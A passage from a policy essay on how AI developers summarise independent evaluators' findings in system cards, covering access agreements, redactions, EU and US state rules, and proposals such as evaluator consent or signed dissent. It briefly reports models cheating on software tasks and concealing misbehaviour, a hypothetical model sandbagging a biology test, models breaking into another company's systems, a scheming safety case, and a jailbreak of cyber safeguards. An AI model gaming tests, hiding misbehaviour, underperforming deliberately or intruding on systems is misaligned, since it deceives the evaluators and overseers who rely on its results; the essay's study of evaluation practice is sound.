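But readers can't check evidence from a list of what is missing. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed, so the vaguest descriptions may conceal the most important material. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

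METR saw far more at Anthropic than in the 2025 pilot, but could show readers a smaller share of it. This is partly a result of deeper access. An evaluator that tests a finished model learns mostly about the model, which the public can soon try for itself. One that spends 11 weeks inside a company learns how the company trains its models, which is information competitors would value highly. Embedded evaluators will therefore know more about the risks than earlier evaluators did, but outsiders may find their reports harder to check.

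### The terms in late 2026

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions". OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded evaluators a month later.

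| Arrangement | Access | The evaluator's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR publishes it; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Internal systems, within a scope agreed with each evaluator | The evaluator publishes it; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

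METR has gained the most from these changes. When its staff reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic could still have stopped publication, but the staff said they expected different terms in future. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

How much METR has gained depends on what "narrow" means in practice. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an evaluator inside the company learns. That assessment began two months before the new terms were announced, so it may have run under older, broader rules. If redactions leave equally large gaps in later assessments, giving up the veto will have changed less than it seemed to, because Anthropic could still remove most of METR's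 reasons for a conclusion even though it couldn't block the conclusion itself.

Anthropic's other evaluators are in a weaker position than METR, and this could affect which risks the public hears about. SecureBio works on biological risk, where detailed findings could help someone build a weapon, so there are good reasons to restrict what it publishes. But if it has less freedom to publish than METR, readers will depend more on Anthropic's account of SecureBio's work.

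OpenAI's right to request a delay is reasonable if an evaluator has found a weakness the company has not yet fixed. A delay that lasts until after a release could be harmful, because customers would make decisions using only the system card. An evaluator can refuse the request, but may find that hard if it wants to be invited back.

In its embedded work, Apollo Research accepts a statement by OpenAI's staff as evidence only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently. Embedded evaluators hear many things in meetings and casual conversation, and some will be out of date or wrong. If an evaluator repeats such a remark in its report, readers may assume that the evaluator has checked it. A formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement, though it may still be wrong. METR has instead labelled unverified statements, for example when it published OpenAI's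 answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Do any of these terms cover the company's own summary?

The announced terms cover what an evaluator may see and what it may publish in its own name. They do not appear to give an evaluator the right to approve, correct or even read what the company says about the evaluator's work in a system card, an announcement or a share filing. OpenAI separately shows evaluators its summaries but does not let them veto the text. Anthropic let METR draft and approve a section of the Opus 5.5 card, but it did so before it announced the new terms, and the announcement did not make this a standing right.

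The new terms help indirectly, because an evaluator that can publish without a veto can contradict a misleading summary. METR did something close to this in November, when it said that "roughly two" would have been a better description than "less than two". But the sentence it corrected had been public since August. A correction is also easy to miss, because it appears on the evaluator's website and people read the company's document.

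Redactions also make it harder for an evaluator to dispute a company's summary of its work. Suppose Anthropic wrote in its next system card that METR's estimates of acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and were therefore inconclusive. Both figures would be accurate. METR could reply that its opinion rested on stronger evidence, and it has the right to say that Anthropic redacted that evidence, but it could not reveal the evidence itself. Readers would have to weigh Anthropic's figures against an assurance from METR that they couldn't check.

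## What do laws and industry standards require of these summaries?

The EU's code of practice for AI and the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois all let developers write the public account of evaluators' findings without the evaluators' approval. They differ in what the regulator gets to see and in whether a misleading account can lead to a fine. Illinois will require developers to publish a report that an outsider has written and signed, but that report will cover an audit of whether the company obeyed the law, not tests of its models.

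| Rules | Must the developer disclose outside testing? | Who writes the public account? | Must the developer file or publish the evaluator's own report? | Can a misleading account lead to a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, to the regulator | The developer | File it, if available and confidentiality allows | Not under the Code itself |
| California SB 53 | Yes, its extent | The developer | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
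| New York RAISE Act | Yes, its extent | The developer | No | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, its extent | The developer | No, but it must publish a yearly audit report | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting described the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They assumed that the obligations covered by the safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

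A company that signs the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate a new model for serious risks before release. It is exempt if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code gives no figure for how much paid work would make an evaluator dependent. It is also unclear whether an evaluator counts as independent if its report needs the company's approval, as METR's needed OpenAI's. This requirement restricts what the evaluator can publish, but not necessarily what it can conclude.

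The company describes the results in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the EU body that checks compliance. It can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The report must contain:

- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- an explanation of whether and how the outside evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model;
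- a description of the access and resources the evaluators had, unless they send this to the AI Office themselves;
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The last item matters most because the AI Office can compare the evaluator's report with the company's version. A company couldn't easily cite its own contracts to withhold the report. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the evaluator owes OpenAI confidentiality, so OpenAI could presumably waive it. But a government evaluator might have its own secrets to protect.

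Under the Code, including an evaluator's report doesn't imply that the company endorses it. Evaluators have no matching protection, although readers of a system card could easily assume that an evaluator named in it agrees with the company's conclusions.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. A company has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the Code doesn't require it to mention outside evaluators. A company could therefore send the AI Office an evaluator's full report and publish a summary that doesn't mention the evaluator.

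The Code gives evaluators stronger rights after a model's release. Companies must then give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed. This access must include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the rules on responsible disclosure, and they can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

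These rights could help an evaluator such as SecureBio, which needed special access for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. If SecureBio thought a system card had misreported its findings, it could apply for access under the Code, run the test again and publish the result. However, the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and customers may have relied on the card for months before the new result is published.

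### The state laws

The three state laws use nearly the same wording on outside testing. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, so a company does not have to report publicly on a dangerous model trained with fewer. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to report on outside testing.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is already in force. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card, so an evaluator section can now be part of a legally required document.

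A developer could probably describe the "extent" of outside involvement in one sentence, such as "Two organisations tested the model for biological risk". It wouldn't have to name the organisations. It would have to summarise their findings only if their tests were part of the risk assessments it carried out under its own published framework, and the law lets the developer decide how much that framework relies on outsiders. California doesn't require outside testing. The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties, but the developer could presumably write that it rarely uses them.

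The more useful rule bans a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An account of biological testing would usually fall under this definition. It is less clear whether accounts of cheating on software tests or of a model's ability to automate AI research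 would. The ban on misleading statements about a company's framework might still cover them, since OpenAI's framework, for example, has a threshold for AI self-improvement.

The original Californian bill had no exemption for good faith. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is now at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. For a company just large enough to be covered, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

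The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the transparency reports required by New York and California as identical. New York has higher penalties for repeat violations, up to $3 million each. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements. That office could perhaps require developers to attach evaluators' reports to their system cards without a new law.

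According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law prohibited large developers from knowingly making false statements or misleading "omissions" in safety documents. The version that takes effect in January doesn't mention omissions, which probably makes it harder to act against a summary that leaves something out. A statement can still mislead because of what is missing from it, an idea that securities law has developed in detail. The new version is stricter in that it drops the word "knowingly", so a company that misleads people through unreasonable carelessness could also be liable.

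All these laws let developers redact trade secrets and information that could harm security from the documents they publish, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But a developer that shortens an evaluator's ten-page report to a paragraph probably doesn't have to tell readers what is missing, because summarizing a report isn't redacting it.

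### The Illinois audits

New York's bill originally required outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that neither New York nor California kept such a requirement in its final law. Illinois adopted an outside auditor requirement in July 2026, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write themselves.

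The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. These details come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, so some may have changed.

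The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, and a high-level summary of the findings.

Readers can therefore compare the developer's summary of the audit with the auditor's own text. Illinois didn't extend this arrangement to evaluators who test models. Developers only have to publish the same kind of summary of those evaluators' findings as in California, though in a machine-readable format.

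The auditor could still catch a misleading account of a model test. In the engrossed bill, the ban on misleading statements is in the same section as the rules the auditor checks. The auditor also gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, which could include an evaluator's unpublished report. But no provision requires the auditor to compare such reports with the system card, and an auditor with hundreds of pages to review may not think to do so.

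According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois law carries the same penalties as New York's, and only the Attorney General can enforce it.

### The voluntary side

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote that November. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

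These deadlines don't determine whether the auditors will look at what companies publish about outside testing. An auditor could check that a company has a process for dealing with evaluators' findings without reading its system card. If the standards require companies to control the accuracy of their public safety documents, the auditors would have a reason to read the card too.

In its August 2025 report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum described its members' practices but did not present them as standards. It wrote that good assessors document their methods, report their results comprehensively and are open about limitations and uncertainties. It did not discuss who should write or approve a developer's public account of those results, or whether assessors should publish their own reports. Its areas for further work included standard ways to report assessments and to share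 findings while protecting confidential information.

### A misleading summary under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer writes in a system card: "An outside laboratory tested the model on 200 questions about producing dangerous pathogens. The model answered 31% correctly, compared with 40% for human experts." Both sentences are true, but the developer left out the laboratory's warning that the model seemed to be underperforming on purpose. Given that warning, the score did not show that the model knew less than the experts.

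Under the EU Code, the AI Office should learn about the warning. The Model Report must include any information relevant to understanding the results, so leaving out the warning would be hard to defend. The company should also attach the laboratory's report if one is available. The AI Office would normally receive all this by release, though it can let a company acting in good faith send the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. The public might never find out, because the published summary needs only a high-level description and the Code doesn't require the AI Office to correct it.

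In California, the Attorney General could argue that the paragraph was materially misleading, since it suggests that experts know more than the model. The case would be fairly strong because the warning undermines the comparison itself. It would be much weaker if the developer had left out only a minor caveat, such as a small sample size.

The developer would probably reply that it had acted in good faith. It might show that it had sent the paragraph to the laboratory, which found no factual errors. An accuracy check like the one OpenAI describes could therefore protect a developer in court even if the evaluator never approved the text. But a written objection from the laboratory would make it very hard for the developer to call the omission reasonable. Although California doesn't require sign-off, a record of the evaluator's opinion of the summary could decide the case.

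The Attorney General would first have to find out about the warning. The developer doesn't have to file the laboratory's report with the state, and the laboratory may have promised to keep its findings confidential. New York has the same weakness unless its new office adds a filing requirement.

Under Illinois law, the state has a better chance of finding out about the omission, because an auditor could see the laboratory's report and call the omission a material deviation. But audits are annual, so this might happen a year or more after the model's release. The auditor could also decide that one misleading paragraph was not material and that the company had substantially complied.

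The voluntary commitments would do little at present. The laboratory in this example was open about the limits of its result, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, but the Forum did not recommend that the developer tell the public about those limits.

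## What would it mean for an evaluator to write or sign the section?

An evaluator could do anything from correcting a few facts in the developer's draft to publishing a signed list of the claims it disputes. Developers already use versions of three of the arrangements in the table. OpenAI labelled its summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol and linked to METR's report. OpenAI also says it shows evaluators its summaries so they can check the facts. Anthropic printed a section that METR had drafted. The others adapt proposals for evaluators' separate reports, or rules from finance and government auditing.

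| Arrangement | Who drafts | What the other side may change | If they disagree near release | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and link | Developer | Nothing | The developer publishes its text | Who wrote the summary, and where to find the evaluator's report |
| Evaluator's own abstract | Evaluator | The developer may cut confidential details | The developer prints the abstract or leaves it out | A short account in the evaluator's words |
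| Fact-check with a deadline | Developer | The evaluator may correct errors | The developer decides, and notes any objection | A summary, and whether the evaluator checked it |
| Written consent | Developer | The evaluator may ask for any change before it consents | The developer can't print the summary | A summary and a dated consent |
| Evaluator-written section | Evaluator | The developer may suggest edits and cut confidential details | The developer prints the version the evaluator approved or leaves it out | The evaluator's full account, inside the card |
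| Signed statement with a reply | Each side drafts its own part | Only confidential details | The card carries both positions | Which claims the evaluator accepts or disputes, and the developer's answer |

The entries on disagreement are mostly illustrations, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published what they do when an evaluator objects to a draft days before a release. The order from weakest to strongest is rough, since many readers would learn more from an unchanged abstract than from a fact-check that leaves the developer's omissions in place.

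### A link or an abstract

A developer can add a label and a link in one line, and this can't delay a release because the evaluator has nothing to approve. But they help only if the evaluator has published a report and readers open it. Without a report, readers can see from the label who wrote the summary, but the label doesn't help them check it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe an even more limited disclosure, which states only that an evaluation took place. They warn that it could create a false sense of security, because readers may take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate. Putting an evaluator's name on a summary that readers can't check carries a similar risk.

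If the system card printed the evaluator's own abstract, people who never open the report would still see the evaluator's words. This illustrative option is a short version of what Zhipu AI once said it had committed to do, which was to reprint an independent report without redactions. The developer could remove confidential details from the abstract but not rephrase anything. It could still drop the abstract at the last minute, unless the access agreement required it to print one.

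The evaluator could also write a bad abstract. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it covers and in what contexts the results apply. An abstract that omits those points could confuse readers as much as a developer's summary does.

Ownership is another problem. OpenAI's published contract excerpts allow for cases in which OpenAI licenses an evaluator's work back to the evaluator for research and publication. This suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. In those cases, the evaluator probably couldn't use copyright to stop OpenAI from editing its abstract.

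### A fact-check with a deadline

OpenAI has not published a deadline for its accuracy checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a fact-check in the opposite direction, in which the developer would get a fixed period to point out errors in the evaluator's report and request redactions. The evaluator would keep control of the text, and the two sides could publish any unresolved disagreement. The hypothetical example of giving the evaluator a fixed period to correct the developer's draft card adapts that proposal.

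The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has detailed protocols for this kind of exchange. Under them, GAO first meets with the agency to confirm that the key facts are correct and complete. It then sends the agency a draft and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comments. If the comments don't arrive in time, GAO can publish without them and give the reason in the report.

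GAO expects the agency to take a single position on the draft and explain any disagreement. GAO then revises the draft where it thinks changes are justified, reports whether the agency agreed, and gives its own position on any disagreement. It typically reprints the agency's letter in an appendix.

Officials can also comment orally, in which case GAO summarises what they said and sends them the summary to verify. OpenAI describes a similar process for evaluators' findings. But an agency that wants its exact words in print can send GAO a letter instead, a choice OpenAI's published terms don't give evaluators.

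The comparison with GAO fails because the company under examination owns the system card. GAO investigates and owns its report, and the agency adds a letter to it, whereas an evaluator would be adding a letter to the developer's document. GAO can also risk an argument with an agency, because the agency can't respond to a harsh report by choosing a different auditor next year, while a developer can choose a different evaluator.

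GAO's timetable wouldn't fit most model releases either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than GAO's shortest normal comment period.

Evaluators might therefore get a day or two to comment, and the terms would have to specify whether silence counts as approval. If it did, a developer could send its draft on a Friday night and announce on Monday that the evaluator had raised no objections. GAO's rule avoids this because readers learn that the comments are missing and why.

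### Written consent

Under a consent rule, the developer could not publish its summary until the evaluator agreed to the wording. This option is an illustration taken from US securities law.

Before a company sells shares or bonds to the public, it normally files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Consents required in special cases*, Rule 436 in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report "as such" in that statement to file the expert's written consent, which must expressly cover the quotation or summary. The company also needs a reviewer's consent if it writes that the reviewer has reviewed information and presents that information on the reviewer's authority as an expert.

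One of the rule's exceptions covers accountants' reviews of unaudited interim figures, which are much less thorough than audits. A three-day test of an unreleased model is arguably closer to such a review than to an audit.

If a similar rule applied to system cards, OpenAI would need METR's approval for any sentence saying that METR "judged" something. A consent clause could copy the approval clause in OpenAI's contract excerpts with the names switched.

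A company that can't get an expert's consent needs the SEC's permission to go ahead without it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application to dispense with consent*, the company must show by affidavit that getting the consent is impracticable or would cause undue hardship, and the SEC must agree before the registration takes effect. Nobody has the SEC's role when a developer releases a model. If an evaluator refused consent the night before a release, most developers would presumably drop the summary and release the model on time.

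Readers would then learn nothing about the test, which could be worse than a slightly flawed summary. The access agreement could prevent this by requiring the developer to print the evaluator's abstract if the two couldn't agree on a summary.

Rule 436 also has a gap that would matter for system cards. PwC, the accounting firm, reproduces SEC staff guidance on purchase price allocations, which divide the price of an acquired business among its assets. Under that guidance, a company that attributes the figures to its own management doesn't need an outside expert's consent, even if management relied partly on the expert's report.

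A developer could use the same approach. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic remarks that external testing was "consistent with" its own determination. The remark names no evaluator, so it is debatable whether it summarises METR's report "as such". A consent rule that didn't cover such sentences would encourage developers to replace attributed summaries with vague ones.

The comparison is weakest on who counts as an expert. Section 7 of the Securities Act, which PwC quotes, names accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". AI evaluators have no licensing exam and no professional body that can expel them for careless work.

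US law also makes consenting experts liable for serious errors in the parts of a registration statement that rest on their authority, which gives them a strong reason to read the text closely. Consenting to a paragraph in a system card wouldn't expose an evaluator to comparable liability. METR, which disclaims any formal oversight role in its reports on OpenAI's models, probably wouldn't want that liability.

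Rule 436 could still affect an AI evaluator directly. If the registration statement for Anthropic's planned share sale summarised METR's findings and attributed them to METR, and METR counted as an expert, Anthropic would need METR's written consent. Anthropic could publish the same summary in a system card without that consent.

### A section the evaluator writes

In the working example, METR's section of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to have somewhat more power over their separate public reports. The evaluator would keep full editorial control. The developer could correct facts and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. They didn't propose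 these terms for system cards, but they could work there too.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings but still require it to disclose the evaluation's purpose and dates. Readers of a system card would then know that the evaluation took place but not what it found. Some developers would settle the disagreement to avoid that embarrassment. Others might accept the embarrassment to keep a damaging result private, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an exit clause would allow this.

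Some disagreements about wording come from a lack of evidence, which editing can't fix. In summer 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. An evaluator that finds a similar gap the day before a launch is unlikely to get four more days to fill it.

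Even if the evaluator writes the whole section, the developer can still describe the findings differently elsewhere in the card, as Anthropic did in its executive summary. Financial auditors face the same problem, and International Standard on Auditing 720 sets out how they should handle it.

The standard covers the parts of a company's annual report that the auditor doesn't audit, such as management's discussion of the year. The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on these parts, but it must read them and consider whether they materially conflict with the accounts or with what it learned during the audit. If it finds a material misstatement, it asks management to correct the text and, if management refuses, tells the board. If the company still doesn't make the correction, the auditor can describe the problem in its own report or, where the law allows, resign.

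A lighter version might be enough for a system card. The evaluator would read every sentence that mentions or relies on its work, and the developer would include any unresolved objections in the card. The evaluator would need to see a nearly finished card, including the executive summary, which the developer may still be rewriting at the last minute.

ISA 720 works partly because auditors compare the company's text with accounts that follow detailed rules. If management claims profits rose and the accounts show they fell, the conflict is obvious. An AI evaluator can compare the developer's text only with its own results, which often cover a single type of risk, and it has no shared standard for what is material. One evaluator might call Anthropic's phrase "consistent with this determination" a material conflict with METR's section, while another might call it a fair summary.

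### A signed statement of agreement and dissent

The evaluator would review the developer's main claims and sign a statement of which it accepts and which it disputes. The developer would print a reply below it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest existing example. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose similar elements for embedded evaluations, including a reply in which the developer explains which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and who is responsible for them. The signed system card statement described here is an illustration that combines these ideas.

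A disagreement just before release does the least damage here, because neither side has to persuade the other. Lack of time is a bigger problem, because an evaluator that receives the developer's claims two days before launch may sign statements it hasn't properly considered.

The claims also have to be precise enough to accept or dispute, and many aren't. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

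*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

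They then disputed the premise that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. One of their counterexamples was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disrupted 8.5 million computers without any stealth. DeepMind could answer that it meant a different kind of harm. Readers of a signed dissent would then struggle to tell whether the two sides disagreed about the model or about a definition.

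That review took six people about a day a week each for three months, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. A developer is unlikely to delay a release by three months to include a comparable statement in its card.

An auditor signs a set of accounts to state its opinion that they follow published accounting rules. An AI evaluator can rarely give a comparable opinion, because few such rules exist for AI evaluation. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI describes the network's guidance for outside evaluators as its first. Until more standards exist, a signature will mainly show that one evaluator holds a particular opinion.

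Cotra thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and tell which evaluators are good. By that standard, signed verdicts with no data would add little.

Who replies last could matter too. GAO answers the agency's objections in its own reports, so it has the last word. In a system card, the developer's reply would come last, and the evaluator might have no chance to answer it.

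### An illustration: the METR passage under two of these arrangements

The drafts below are invented, and METR may have been content with the paragraph OpenAI published in its GPT-5.6 card. The first draft is written as if OpenAI had needed METR's written consent and METR had asked for the most important missing points.

> METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the length of task it can complete on its own. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. Counting them as failures gives about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and noted that the model also concealed misbehaviour. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and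 the long-term trend in AI capabilities, METR does not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI R&D or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR consented in writing to the preceding sentences. OpenAI's own view, which it did not ask METR about, is that the cheating may partly reflect training meant to make the model more persistent.

This draft has about 155 words and OpenAI's paragraph has about 190, so these points would have fit in the same space. The draft still omits METR's warning about future models, and METR might have withheld its consent because of that.

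Four weeks before it published the preview card, OpenAI had recommended reporting this kind of figure. Its playbook advised evaluators to show which successes they had disqualified, why, and "how much the result depends on that judgment". Its example was METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which an estimate of roughly 13 hours fell to about 6 after METR discounted successes that came from cheating. The advice concerned evaluators' own reports, but readers of a system card need the information just as much.

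In the second draft, OpenAI's paragraph stays as it is and METR adds a signed statement:

| OpenAI's claim | METR's position |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D | Agrees, because of other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, not the time horizon result |
| The model is below the High level for AI self-improvement | Not assessed; METR believes only that it is below Critical, the next level up |
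| The cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence | Not assessed; METR believes prompts and task wording can also affect the rate |

METR could add a note on the concealed misbehaviour and its warning about future models. OpenAI might reply that its own tests support classifying the model below High.

The statement contains no outright dissent. Its main use would be to stop readers from assuming that METR had endorsed OpenAI's classification or its explanation of the cheating. A form with only "agree" and "disagree" would have hidden the fact that METR had not assessed them, so "not assessed" may be the most useful part of the design.

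The two arrangements would affect OpenAI's six sentences differently:

| Subject of OpenAI's sentence | With written consent | With a signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test and what it measures | Shorter, same meaning | No change |
| The effect of cheating on the result | Gains the lowest and highest estimates | No change |
| The "unusually high" cheating rate and the unreliable result | States that the rate was a record; adds concealment | No change, but METR's note mentions concealment |
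| OpenAI's explanation of the cheating | Moves to a separate paragraph under OpenAI's name | No change, but METR marks it "not assessed" |
| The comparison with OpenAI's internal experiments | Dropped here, though OpenAI could keep it in its own paragraph | No change |
| METR's judgement on automated AI R&D | Cites the long-term trend instead of incident reports; adds the Critical threshold | No change, but METR gives its own reasons beside it |

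Requiring METR's consent would fix the sentence on METR's judgement about AI R&D, which is the most likely of the six to mislead. The signed statement would leave that sentence in the card, and readers would have to notice that METR's reasons were different. But consent would not correct OpenAI's overstatement of the role of persistence in its own experiments, because METR would have no say over claims about OpenAI's work.

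## Why do developers keep control of the text, and do their reasons hold?

Developers have good reasons to remove some facts from an account of outside testing and to correct mistakes in it, but much weaker reasons to choose the wording of an evaluator's conclusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly given versions of the first three reasons in the table, mainly to explain why they limit what becomes public rather than why they themselves write the summaries in their cards. The other five are the best arguments a developer could make, inferred from how launches work and from the law.

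| Developer's reason | Does it justify removing information? | Does it justify choosing the words of the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Only where the conclusion itself reveals a secret |
| Information useful to attackers | Yes | Only where the conclusion itself helps an attacker |
| Evaluators' mistakes | It justifies correcting them | No |
| Release dates | It justifies a deadline | No |
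| A readable, consistent document | It justifies a word limit | No |
| Legal liability | Yes, if a statement is false or misleading | Only for the developer's own claims |
| One accountable author | No | Only for the developer's own claims |
| Control of the launch message | No | No |

### Secrets and dangerous details

Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't publish for commercial reasons. There is also a safety argument for withholding it. If competitors could learn from a system card how Anthropic trains its models, Anthropic would probably stop sharing that information with evaluators, who would then know less about the risks. METR accepts the point and calls confidentiality review very reasonable.

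Leaks are a realistic worry. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for running public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. METR already had strict rules. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

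Developers should therefore be careful about what they give evaluators. But an evaluator that checks a paragraph about its own findings already has those findings, so asking it to approve the text adds very little to the risk of a leak.

Developers have an even better case for removing details that could help attackers, and they can do so without hiding the finding. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators describes how the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyber attacks. The Institute found a universal jailbreak, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied it to all the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook leaves out the jailbreak itself, but readers can still see how serious the finding was.

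Sometimes an evaluator's conclusion reveals a secret. If an evaluator wrote that a new training technique had doubled a model's skill at chemistry, competitors would learn that the technique works. The developer could fairly ask the evaluator to leave out the technique, but that wouldn't entitle the developer to rewrite the rest.

Removing details from a system card to hide a capability from competitors may also hide a useful safeguard from them. Cotra argues that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published material. Researchers at AI companies have told her that they read other companies' system cards for practical ideas on training and monitoring.

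Outside evaluators can help where a company must keep its evidence private. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that assessors can turn private evidence into conclusions that can be shared. This works only if the conclusion is the assessor's own, because readers still have to trust the company if it chooses the wording.

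### Evaluators' mistakes

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Its playbook makes a strong case that an outside test can go wrong. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated networks when the test software kept a condensed record of earlier steps, so an evaluator using simpler software would have underestimated the model. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Tests can also contain wrong answer keys or unsolvable tasks.

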